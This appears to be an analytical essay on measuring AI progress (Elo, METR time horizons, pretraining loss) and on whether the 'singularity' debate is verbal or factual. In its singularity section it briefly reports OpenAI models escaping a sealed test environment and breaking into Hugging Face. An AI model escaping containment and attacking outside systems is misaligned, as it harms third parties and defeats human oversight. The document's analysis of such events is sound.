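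AI researchers usually measure a system's capability by the share of tasks it solves in a set called a benchmark. Any ranking that combines several benchmarks depends on how much weight each one gets.

Researchers also disagree about what they should rank. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently. Ord explains that intelligence in this sense is capability per unit of input, such as training data, built-in knowledge or computing power. If two programs play a new game equally well, but one needed 100 practice games and the other ten million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. A company that improved a program only by giving it more practice would make it more capable but not more intelligent in this sense.

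Even a ranking that everyone accepted would leave the gaps between systems undefined. Chess ratings are an example. In the Elo system, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Suppose chess programs gain 50 points a year, and we compare them with a fixed opponent who starts out equal to them:

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Expected score |
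|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The same progress in chess programs is linear when measured in Elo, exponential when measured in the odds, and ever slower when measured in the expected score. Ord notes that some papers contrast the linear progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere, though they could equally call the progress in chess exponential.

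Chess players agree that the aim is to win, which is a reason to prefer the odds of winning as a scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability as a whole has no comparable scale. The claim that AI is "improving exponentially" requires a cardinal scale, but one more point on a benchmark may reflect a large or a tiny gain in ability.

Lewis allows that people can often tell which of two gaps in intelligence is larger without being able to measure either. That may be enough for Chalmers's definition of superintelligence, which compares the gap between a machine and humans with the gap between humans and mice. It is not enough for a growth equation, which requires a number for every gap.

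### What survives a change of scale

Here is Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before, on three scales: the speed A, the number of doublings so far (the base-2 logarithm of A), and B = 1 − 1/A.

| Years | A | Doublings | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 3 | 0.875 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 4 | 0.9375 |

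The quantity A has a finite-time singularity at year four. So does the number of doublings, because infinitely many doublings happen before then. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. Similar measures either both have a singularity at t* or both lack one.

Taking logarithms can, however, remove super-exponential growth. If A = 2^(2^t), its base-2 logarithm is 2^t, which grows exponentially, and the logarithm of that is t, which grows linearly. Two researchers could therefore agree on every observation but disagree about whether growth is super-exponential, because one plots A and the other plots its logarithm. They could not disagree in this way about a finite-time singularity, because if A tends to infinity at a finite time, so does its logarithm.

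They could still get different results from the test that Jafari and colleagues proposed, in which a slope above 1 on logarithmic axes is a warning. If dA/dt = cA^1.39, the slope is 1.39 at every level. Now let x = log A, using natural logarithms. Dividing the growth law by A gives

dx/dt = cA^0.39 = c e^(0.39x)

On the x scale, the slope is 0.39x, which stays below 1 until x reaches about 2.6. If A starts at 1, it has risen 13-fold by then. An observer tracking x would see no warning during that rise, even though A and x go to infinity on the same date. Ord suggests that observers can look for the same signature whether they use a measure or its logarithm, but this is reliable only once A is large.

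B puts all systems in the same order as A does, but it is not similar to A. In the speed explosion A = 4/(4 − t), so B = t/4, which rises in a straight line and reaches 1 at year four. A ranking alone therefore cannot settle whether anything "explodes", and anyone who says that intelligence will explode is also making a claim about the correct spacing between systems.

On both scales, the process passes every finite level of A before t*. The level A = 1,000 is the same as B = 0.999, and the process reaches it after 3.996 years on either scale. If that is the level at which a machine can run a chip factory without help, the date on which machines can do so doesn't depend on the scale. The equation doesn't specify which abilities correspond to which levels, and some abilities might not correspond to any finite level of A. The straight line for B could continue past 1, to systems that have no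 value of A because A reaches infinity at B = 1.

Some comparisons of speed also don't depend on the scale. Suppose AI brings research to every stage in a tenth of the time that people would have needed alone. This is true on any scale, because it compares how long it takes to reach the same stages and requires only that we can put the stages in order. However, nobody can observe how long people would have taken alone, so the tenfold figure has to be an estimate.

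### Infinities that come from the measure

Some infinities in physics result from the choice of coordinates. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contains one at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that other coordinates remove this infinity, but no coordinates remove the one at the centre.

Ord gives an example for AI using the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose a system makes 10 mistakes per 100 hours of work, and its engineers lower that number by one each month. After t months, the mean time between failures is 100/(10 − t) hours. It rises from 10 hours to 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and goes to infinity at ten. Over the same ten months, the share of hour-long tasks that the system completes without a mistake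 rises from about 90% to 95%, then 99%, then 100%.

Whether capability can go to infinity depends on the measure, as Ord observes, though most people who study intelligence explosions assume that it cannot. A pocket calculator that never made a mistake would have an infinite mean time between failures without being infinitely intelligent. Few real systems become perfectly reliable, but perfect reliability is not paradoxical.

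The reverse is just as easy, since replacing a score on the bounded universal intelligence measure with 1/(1 − score) removes the upper limit.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced a widely used measure of this kind in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes successfully in half of its attempts. If each hour's worth of human work carried the same risk of a mistake that makes the model fail, the horizon would be 69% of the mean time between failures.

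METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an update found that they doubled about every 3.5 months among more recent models, or grew roughly tenfold a year. Lewis cites horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026.

Models have since been becoming too capable for the test to measure. METR (2026) reported that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. The longest tasks take 16 hours, and Ord notes that METR says the current version cannot estimate horizons beyond that. The test can still indicate that a model's horizon exceeds 16 hours. At a doubling every 3.5 months, a horizon grows from 12 hours to 16 in about six weeks. In April 2026, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*,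 warned that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were reporting that the capabilities most relevant to AI research had become harder to measure.

Below that limit, the growth rate of the horizons is more trustworthy than their lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying all the horizons by the same number is a change of unit, which doesn't affect the doubling time.

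The spacing is more doubtful. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6's was 426 minutes longer. If capability were proportional to the horizon, one new version would have been a bigger advance than the whole earlier history of computing, which Lewis finds implausible. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is about 1.3 doublings. Lewis also found that each doubling of the horizon goes with a gain of about six percentage points in the share of METR's tasks a model solves. Steady gains in this share therefore appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

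AI progress looks much less dramatic on other indexes. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026. In those seven months, a horizon that doubled every 3.5 months would have quadrupled. The 6% rise in score does not mean that capability rose by 6%, because the zero point of Epoch's index is a convention.

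Even successive doublings of an AI's time horizon may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Lengthening a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

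If a model's horizon went to infinity, the model could reliably complete tasks of any length, provided they were of the kind in the test. Ord points out that it might still be uncreative or slow to learn from new experience, and that another system might solve harder problems with far less computing power. A finite-time singularity also requires generation times to fall rapidly. Ord doubts that growth in such a measure would lead to this, because the measure goes up when a system can work for longer, not when it works faster.

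### Growth in efficiency and growth in intelligence

Most recent growth models avoid the spacing problem by using A to represent software efficiency. Efficiency has a natural cardinal scale, since a program that gets the same result with half the computing power is twice as efficient. Davidson and colleagues, for example, assume AI that can already do research as well as people and then track how efficiently it uses computing power. Efficiency gains add AI researchers, but no individual researcher has to improve. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion.

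Extra labour does not always make up for missing ability. A thousand copies of an average chess player can examine more moves than one, but they may still lose to a grandmaster. Ord suspects that present methods might fail at some intellectual tasks even with unlimited computing power. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, but many tasks cannot be checked this way. If Ord is right, efficiency could go to infinity in the model while machines stayed below the human level at some kinds of work.

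Ord also offers a defence of these models, that they set a lower bound on the speed of progress. AI researchers could make their successors more intelligent as well as cheaper to run, and presumably would whenever that brought faster progress. Having this extra option cannot make the fastest available path slower.

The reply is sound within its limits, but it relies on every assumption of the efficiency model. If a shortage of computing power for experiments stops efficiency from exploding, the lower bound no longer guarantees an explosion of any kind. Even if efficiency does explode, the bound applies to the amount of research labour, and the model has no equation that converts labour into intelligence. Ord accepts that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing.

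Chollet's definition separates the two kinds of explosion differently. If the relevant input is computing power, a program that learns the same skills with half the computing power has become more intelligent, so some gains in software efficiency are gains in intelligence. If the relevant input is data, that program is no more intelligent than before if it still needs as many examples.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

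In late 2026 AI companies began to publish how well their language models predict text, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks. Models learn to predict text in pretraining, the first stage in building them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record on this measure and proposes that developers use it for comparisons and shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards progress in prediction as the key to understanding advances in AI.

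The measure has several names, including loss and log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. For each token in a test text, one finds the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A loss of 0.91 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.91), or about 40%. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures:

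| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on OpenAI code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability of the right token grew by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second. The ratio of the two slopes depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

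"Seven times faster" thus compares two slopes on the loss scale, and nobody knows how much ability a given fall in loss represents. Loss fell about twice as much from GPT-4 to the mathematics model as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but that does not make the advance twice as big in any other sense. Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which losses.

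The loss scale also has a floor. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would go from 0.76 to zero in just under five years, and the model would then predict every token with certainty. That is impossible for real code, because programmers make arbitrary choices, such as what to name a variable, so the line has to flatten before then. Plotting 1 divided by the loss would turn the same straight line into a curve with a finite-time singularity, but that singularity would result only from the choice of measure.

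Loss also omits much of what makes models capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The slow line before 2026 therefore covers years when models improved greatly by other means, so the later acceleration looks larger than it would on a broader measure.

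Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of this omission for models whose weights are public. Among reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch's index still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models.

Techkoll reports that two broader measures, Epoch's index and METR's own capability index, did not start improving faster in 2026 when the losses of OpenAI's models did. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that such gains can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. An earlier acceleration, around 2024, also depended on the measure. Epoch AI found it in other metrics but not in one based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts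 to submit working code and no external tools.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the break in OpenAI's record occurred because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of accumulated human research at once. Don't Worry About the Vase reports Ord's concern that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of measurement. It doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test set is small. Anthropic's losses also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, which makes a pure artefact less likely, although the change is less clear than OpenAI's and the two companies used different test data.

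If gw is right, the fall should slow down once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas. If AI systems are already speeding up pretraining research, progress should keep accelerating, although a floor on the loss could hide this. Two straight lines are consistent with both explanations.

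## Which disagreements are about words and which are about facts

Some disagreements about the singularity would disappear if everyone used the word in the same way. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers proposed a test for identifying such disagreements. The two sides try to state what they disagree about without using the disputed word. If they find a statement that one accepts and the other rejects, and both understand it in the same way, they disagree at least partly about facts. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably verbal.

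Chalmers borrows an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the trunk between them, and two sides disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. If they stop using the words "go round", they have nothing left to argue about, because both agree that he passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel and never gets behind its back.

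The test can fail for very basic words, such as "ought", which may have no simpler replacement. "Singularity" is not one of them, since writers routinely explain it in other words.

### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Altman said this on the Relentless podcast on 25 July 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Elon Musk made a similar claim on X. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he cited AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics.

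Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter write in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that the term "has a precise meaning", which they take from Vinge. They define it as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself, so that progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control. They argue that today's AI meets neither condition.

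Their definition is narrower than Vinge's, which also included people made superhuman by technology. It also conflicts with their own argument that humans and machines are not on a single ladder of intelligence. If asking which is more intelligent "does not compute", as they write, nobody can tell whether a machine has met the definition, and the term has no precise meaning after all. They could repair the definition by naming the tasks at which machines must do better than humans.

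Chalmers's three senses of "singularity" show where Altman and his critics disagree. The core sense has two rows in the table because a feedback loop can be under way without being complete.

| Sense | What "we are in the singularity" would mean | Where the two sides stand |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | AI is changing technology so fast that nobody can foresee the consequences | They disagree about what recent events show |
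| Core, under way | AI systems do some of the work of building better AI systems | They agree that this is happening |
| Core, complete | AI systems build more capable successors without human direction | The critics deny it, and so does OpenAI's own report |
| Strict | Speed and intelligence will pass every finite level by some date | Neither side claims this |

Whether we are "in" the singularity when AI helps to improve AI but people still direct the work is a question about words. Riemer and Peter accept that AI models generate training data and write code that improves the systems around them, but they stress that people start and direct the process. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's own laboratory in much the same way. Its agents do a growing share of the work, while people set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up a system. Jon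 Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that AI improving AI is "certainly a thing slowly arriving", though he called Musk's claim nonsense and compared the process to using tools to make better tools.

Riemer and Peter also point out that a model's weights do not change while it runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. This would be a strong objection to the claim that a single model is rewriting itself, but not to Good's mechanism, in which a machine designs a successor and need not change itself.

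Other critics set a higher threshold. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of AI companies, uses the word for a stage at which AI can do anything an expert can do, and much more. He calls the idea that AI has passed this point "laughable". He and the AI researcher Miles Brundage have listed ten tasks that AI should do at least as well as the best human experts before anyone calls it artificial general intelligence. These include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Altman's remark contradicts Marcus only if Altman also meant that AI could do all of these things.

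Some disagreements about the singularity in the loose sense are about facts. Musk treats the break-ins as evidence that AI has crossed a threshold, while Crowcroft and Marcus say that ordinary security precautions would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Engineers could investigate this dispute without using the word "singularity". The neuroscientist Anil Seth adds that feeling we are at a turning point is poor evidence that we are, because every point on an exponential curve looks like a turning point. If a quantity doubles each year, next year's gain is always twice last year's.

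The two sides' forecasts are also in tension. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, while Crowcroft thinks artificial general intelligence is "a long, long way off". Both could be right, because OpenAI's system could arrive on time and still lack abilities Crowcroft requires of general intelligence.

A verbal dispute can still have practical consequences when officials adopt the disputed term. A US executive order now directs federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", the law firm Arnold & Porter reported in November 2026, so the label no longer matches the concept that Bostrom and Chalmers defined.

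### Private meanings and private judgements

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) conclude that the disagreement about whether AI will transform society is mostly subjective and philosophical. This might support critics who say that the debate only compares personal notions. Fisher and Severini divide the participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, consider a transformation inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, consider it likely. Transformationalists and skeptics disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and what path technology follows in the long run.

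The camps may still mean the same things by their words. Suppose two people agree exactly on what would count as AI systems doing all AI research by 2035. One puts the probability at 60% because she expects past acceleration to continue, and the other at 5% because most technologies he has studied levelled off. Banning the word "singularity" would not bring their estimates closer, because they are judging the same claim and differ in their personal judgements about history.

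History can also show that such judgements are wrong. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams turned the doubling of coal extraction into a general law of acceleration. He went on to predict, wrongly, that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil answers examples like coal by saying that each technology levels off but a newer one takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. This is also a claim about history, and testing it fairly would mean choosing the technologies before looking at their curves.

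Interviews with AI researchers give more direct evidence about meanings. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The lead author sorted the answers into themes, and the AI model Claude classified each person's position on the main questions.

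Field and colleagues report that the researchers they interviewed used "singularity", "intelligence explosion", "takeoff" and "recursive improvement" in relatively similar ways. This is weaker evidence of a shared meaning than it seems, because the interviewers defined "intelligence explosion" when the term first came up. They did not define "singularity", and one company researcher explained it as an event horizon beyond which he could not see, which is Vinge's idea and not Good's.

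The supplied definition was also imprecise about growth. It described AI systems that build better ones "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth". But growth is faster than exponential if each round brings a larger percentage gain and takes less time than the one before. Two researchers could both accept the definition and picture quite different growth curves.

The disagreements that Field and colleagues found were mostly about facts:

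- Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.
- Sixteen doubted that growth would be explosive, for technical reasons. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.
- Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.
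- Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the former to be harder to automate.

Twenty-two of the interviews also covered milestones or evidence that would change the interviewee's mind. One academic wanted to see AI write 10,000 lines of code without an error, and a company researcher was waiting for a 40-hour time horizon on METR's test. People who differed only in what they meant by a word would find it hard to name such milestones.

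Naming a milestone does not guarantee that anyone will notice when AI reaches it. At the recent pace, the horizon would grow from 12 hours in early 2026 to 40 hours in about six months. Models may therefore have passed the 40-hour milestone during 2026, but METR's test does not cover horizons that long.

The counts can't be read as a poll of the field, because only 14% of those invited took part and ten of the 25 participants came through the interviewers' contacts and recommendations. The split between companies and universities may also reflect incentives. Academics told the interviewers that talk of an intelligence explosion could make them look like cranks, while sceptics noted that companies have investors to impress.

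Several interviewees saw a drawback in defining "red lines" exactly. Red lines are limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. A forecaster said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it tracks the danger people are worried about. For example, a rule could require a pause when a model scores 90% on a coding benchmark. Everyone could tell when a model had reached that score, but a model might reach it long before an intelligence explosion, or an explosion might begin without any model reaching it.

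### Why new data may not bring the sides together

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants often talked past each other. The cause was that they had different models of how automation proceeds:

| Model | What happens as AI does more of the research | Result |
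|---|---|---|
| Productivity multiplier, "explosion" | The boost to research grows from perhaps 20% to a thousandfold, and no bottleneck lasts long | AI becomes far more capable than people |
| Productivity multiplier, "fizzle" | Automation continues, but the extra research yields too little to keep the process going | Capability levels off early |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks resist automation and limit the overall speed | Progress stays manageable |
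| Expanding pie | Progress keeps creating new tasks that only people can do | Progress may be fast, but people stay central |

The "explosion" version corresponds roughly to a returns ratio r above 1, and the "fizzle" version to r below 1. All four models start with AI doing more and more of the work, so we cannot tell them apart from early data on automation.

Toner and colleagues found that each camp can explain away contrary evidence. In 2025, AI models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that someone would soon fix. When AI takes over more research tasks, the fast-progress camp sees the start of a feedback loop, but the slow-progress camp replies that the easiest tasks would naturally be automated first.

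People who start with very different probabilities can come to nearly agree if they interpret the evidence the same way. Suppose Ana gives fast progress an 80% chance and Ben gives it 20%. They then see five independent results, each of which they both consider twice as likely if progress will be fast as if it won't. Each result doubles the odds, so Ana ends at 99% and Ben at 89%. But if Ben thinks the results are equally likely either way, he stays at 20% no matter how many he sees. He and Ana then disagree about what the evidence means, and they can make progress on that only by finding an observation they predict differently.

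A dispute about Anthropic in late 2026 followed this pattern. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) reported an outside finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's evaluators had seen internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

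Many readers credited the acceleration to coding agents, but the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. On Epoch AI's index, the pace of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length, and at Anthropic in late 2025. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration across the industry, the leading models should now be improving at four times the original rate, but they are improving at about twice that rate.

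These explanations lead to different predictions. If the speed-up was a one-off gain from a new training method, progress should continue at its new, steady pace. If agents are responsible, the pace should rise again as they improve, and other companies with similar agents should speed up too. The observation would be most useful if both sides committed to these predictions before the data arrived.

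Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how quickly AI progresses from engineering to running experiments, then to having ideas, and finally to setting the direction of research. They knew of no benchmarks for the last two skills. The camps' predictions also differ most on those two, and AI may not acquire them until shortly before full automation.

### Accepting the definition and disputing the growth

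Thorstad criticises the singularity hypothesis without disputing what "singularity" means. He adopts a definition from *Singularity Hypotheses* that requires a quantity, accelerating growth in it, and a resulting break in human history. He chooses general intelligence as the quantity. He takes doubts about that concept seriously, but grants for the sake of argument that it makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

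Thorstad considers this claim so extraordinary that it needs very strong evidence. He then gives four reasons to expect growth to slow:

1. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
2. A single bottleneck can hold back the whole process.
3. Physical resources and the laws of physics limit hardware.
4. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

Thorstad's main example of ideas getting harder to find is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Economists' models of AI already include this effect, as Thorstad acknowledges, and they still allow an explosion when r exceeds 1.

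His own figures illustrate this. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by 2^21.5, or about three million. Set against the 18-fold rise in effort, this gives the returns ratio:

r = log(3,000,000) / log(18) ≈ 14.9 / 2.9 ≈ 5

Ideas became harder to find, yet r was well above the threshold of 1. Thorstad can answer that this ratio describes the past and that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end soon, if it hasn't already. If r later fell below 1, rapid growth would be followed by a plateau. The factual question that matters would then be how far capability gets before the plateau.

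Thorstad's objection works better against Bostrom. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom supposes that constant research effort doubles AI capability every 18 months. This means β = 0 in the growth equation, so ideas never get harder to find. If AI then does the research and λ is 1, ε is also 1, and capability reaches infinity at a finite date. The 18-fold rise in effort shows that β was above zero for chips. That removes Bostrom's support for his particular curve, but an explosion only requires β to be smaller than λ.

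Thorstad supports his claim about intelligence and computing power with examples from chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This argument depends on the scale used, since a linear rise in a player's chess rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. He asks his opponents to name a measure that has grown exponentially, and METR's time horizon, which appeared after his paper, is an obvious candidate. But he also asks them to show that the quantity they measure makes machines better at designing machines, and nobody has shown this for time horizons.

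He adds that the best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and that few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. This part of the dispute is partly about words. If his opponents talk about the efficiency of AI research instead of intelligence, they don't have to defend the larger claim, but they then have to explain how gains in efficiency would produce the break in history he is asking about.

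### The returns ratio

Once the terms are defined, three factual questions remain: how large r is, how short the generation time can become, and how much slow experiments or a shortage of computing power would hold research back. Companies have begun to publish relevant figures, but most of these figures measure activity.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives estimates of yearly gains in software efficiency with error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. If research effort grows at a continuous rate of 1.15 a year, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, then r is about 0.08 at the lower end and about 5 at the upper end. Plausible values lie well inside this range, but we cannot tell from published efficiency data alone whether r is above or below 1.

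OpenAI's figures from September 2026 measure effort. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 days for each human working day, up from less than one before June. Research labour would have grown 4.1-fold if a day of an agent's work were worth a full day of a researcher's, and by 31% if it were worth a tenth as much.

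Other figures in the report suggest that a day of an agent's work is worth less than a day of a person's. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind these numbers. Li and colleagues also stress that the figures are not estimates of effective research labour or of r.

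In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes a related measure, the share of AI research and development that AI performs. This share is easier to compare over time than a count of agents, but it doesn't translate directly into speed, because the work left to people can delay the rest.

### Generation time

A finite-time singularity depends on generation time, which is how long a company takes to build its next model, but neither OpenAI's figures nor Anthropic's three proposed measures include it. Anthropic's other two measures cover how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its computing power. Toner and colleagues recommend tracking the gap between the models companies use internally and those they release. This would show how far outsiders' knowledge lags behind, but not the generation time.

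Anthropic has published one figure that bears indirectly on the question. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A company using 100,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

This makes a generation time of about a month conceivable, counting only training and not the time needed to find new methods, run experiments and test the finished model. backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic later confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed out that "most" still allows the largest models to have used more.

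### Computing power and experiments

Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of AI capabilities in recent years, which seems to favour the view that software could improve rapidly without more chips. But he called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research because developers need it to find the better algorithms, so a model that takes little computing power to train can still depend on years of experiments that used a lot of it.

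Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build this dependence into a model. They assume that investment in computing power also drives algorithmic progress, which rules out an explosion from software alone. They note that computing power and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and derive from this that the two growth rates must be proportional. If computing power grew half as fast, time horizons would take twice as long to double.

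The result follows from the assumption and the steady trends, so it isn't independent evidence for the assumption. When algorithms and computing power improve together for years, the data don't show how much algorithms would improve without more computing power. Kaplan's figure doesn't settle this either, since it covers the training of released models and not the experiments that came before.

Another difficulty is that some algorithms help more at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and much larger ones four times as efficient. If researchers credit the method with the fourfold gain, they count some of the benefit of extra chips as progress in software and overestimate what software could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

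Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for a software-only explosion, but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and computing power changes little between measurements. His conclusion rests on this guess, and he asks companies to publish the data that would test it.

OpenAI's report contains some evidence that its researchers are short of computing power. In August 2026 the company restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, for security reasons. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had other uses for it. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record that month, but the supply of chips had grown as well, so the figures do not show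 how much of the increase came from AI agents. Randomly assigning computing budgets, as Ho and Whitfill propose, would separate the effect of AI agents from the effect of more chips.
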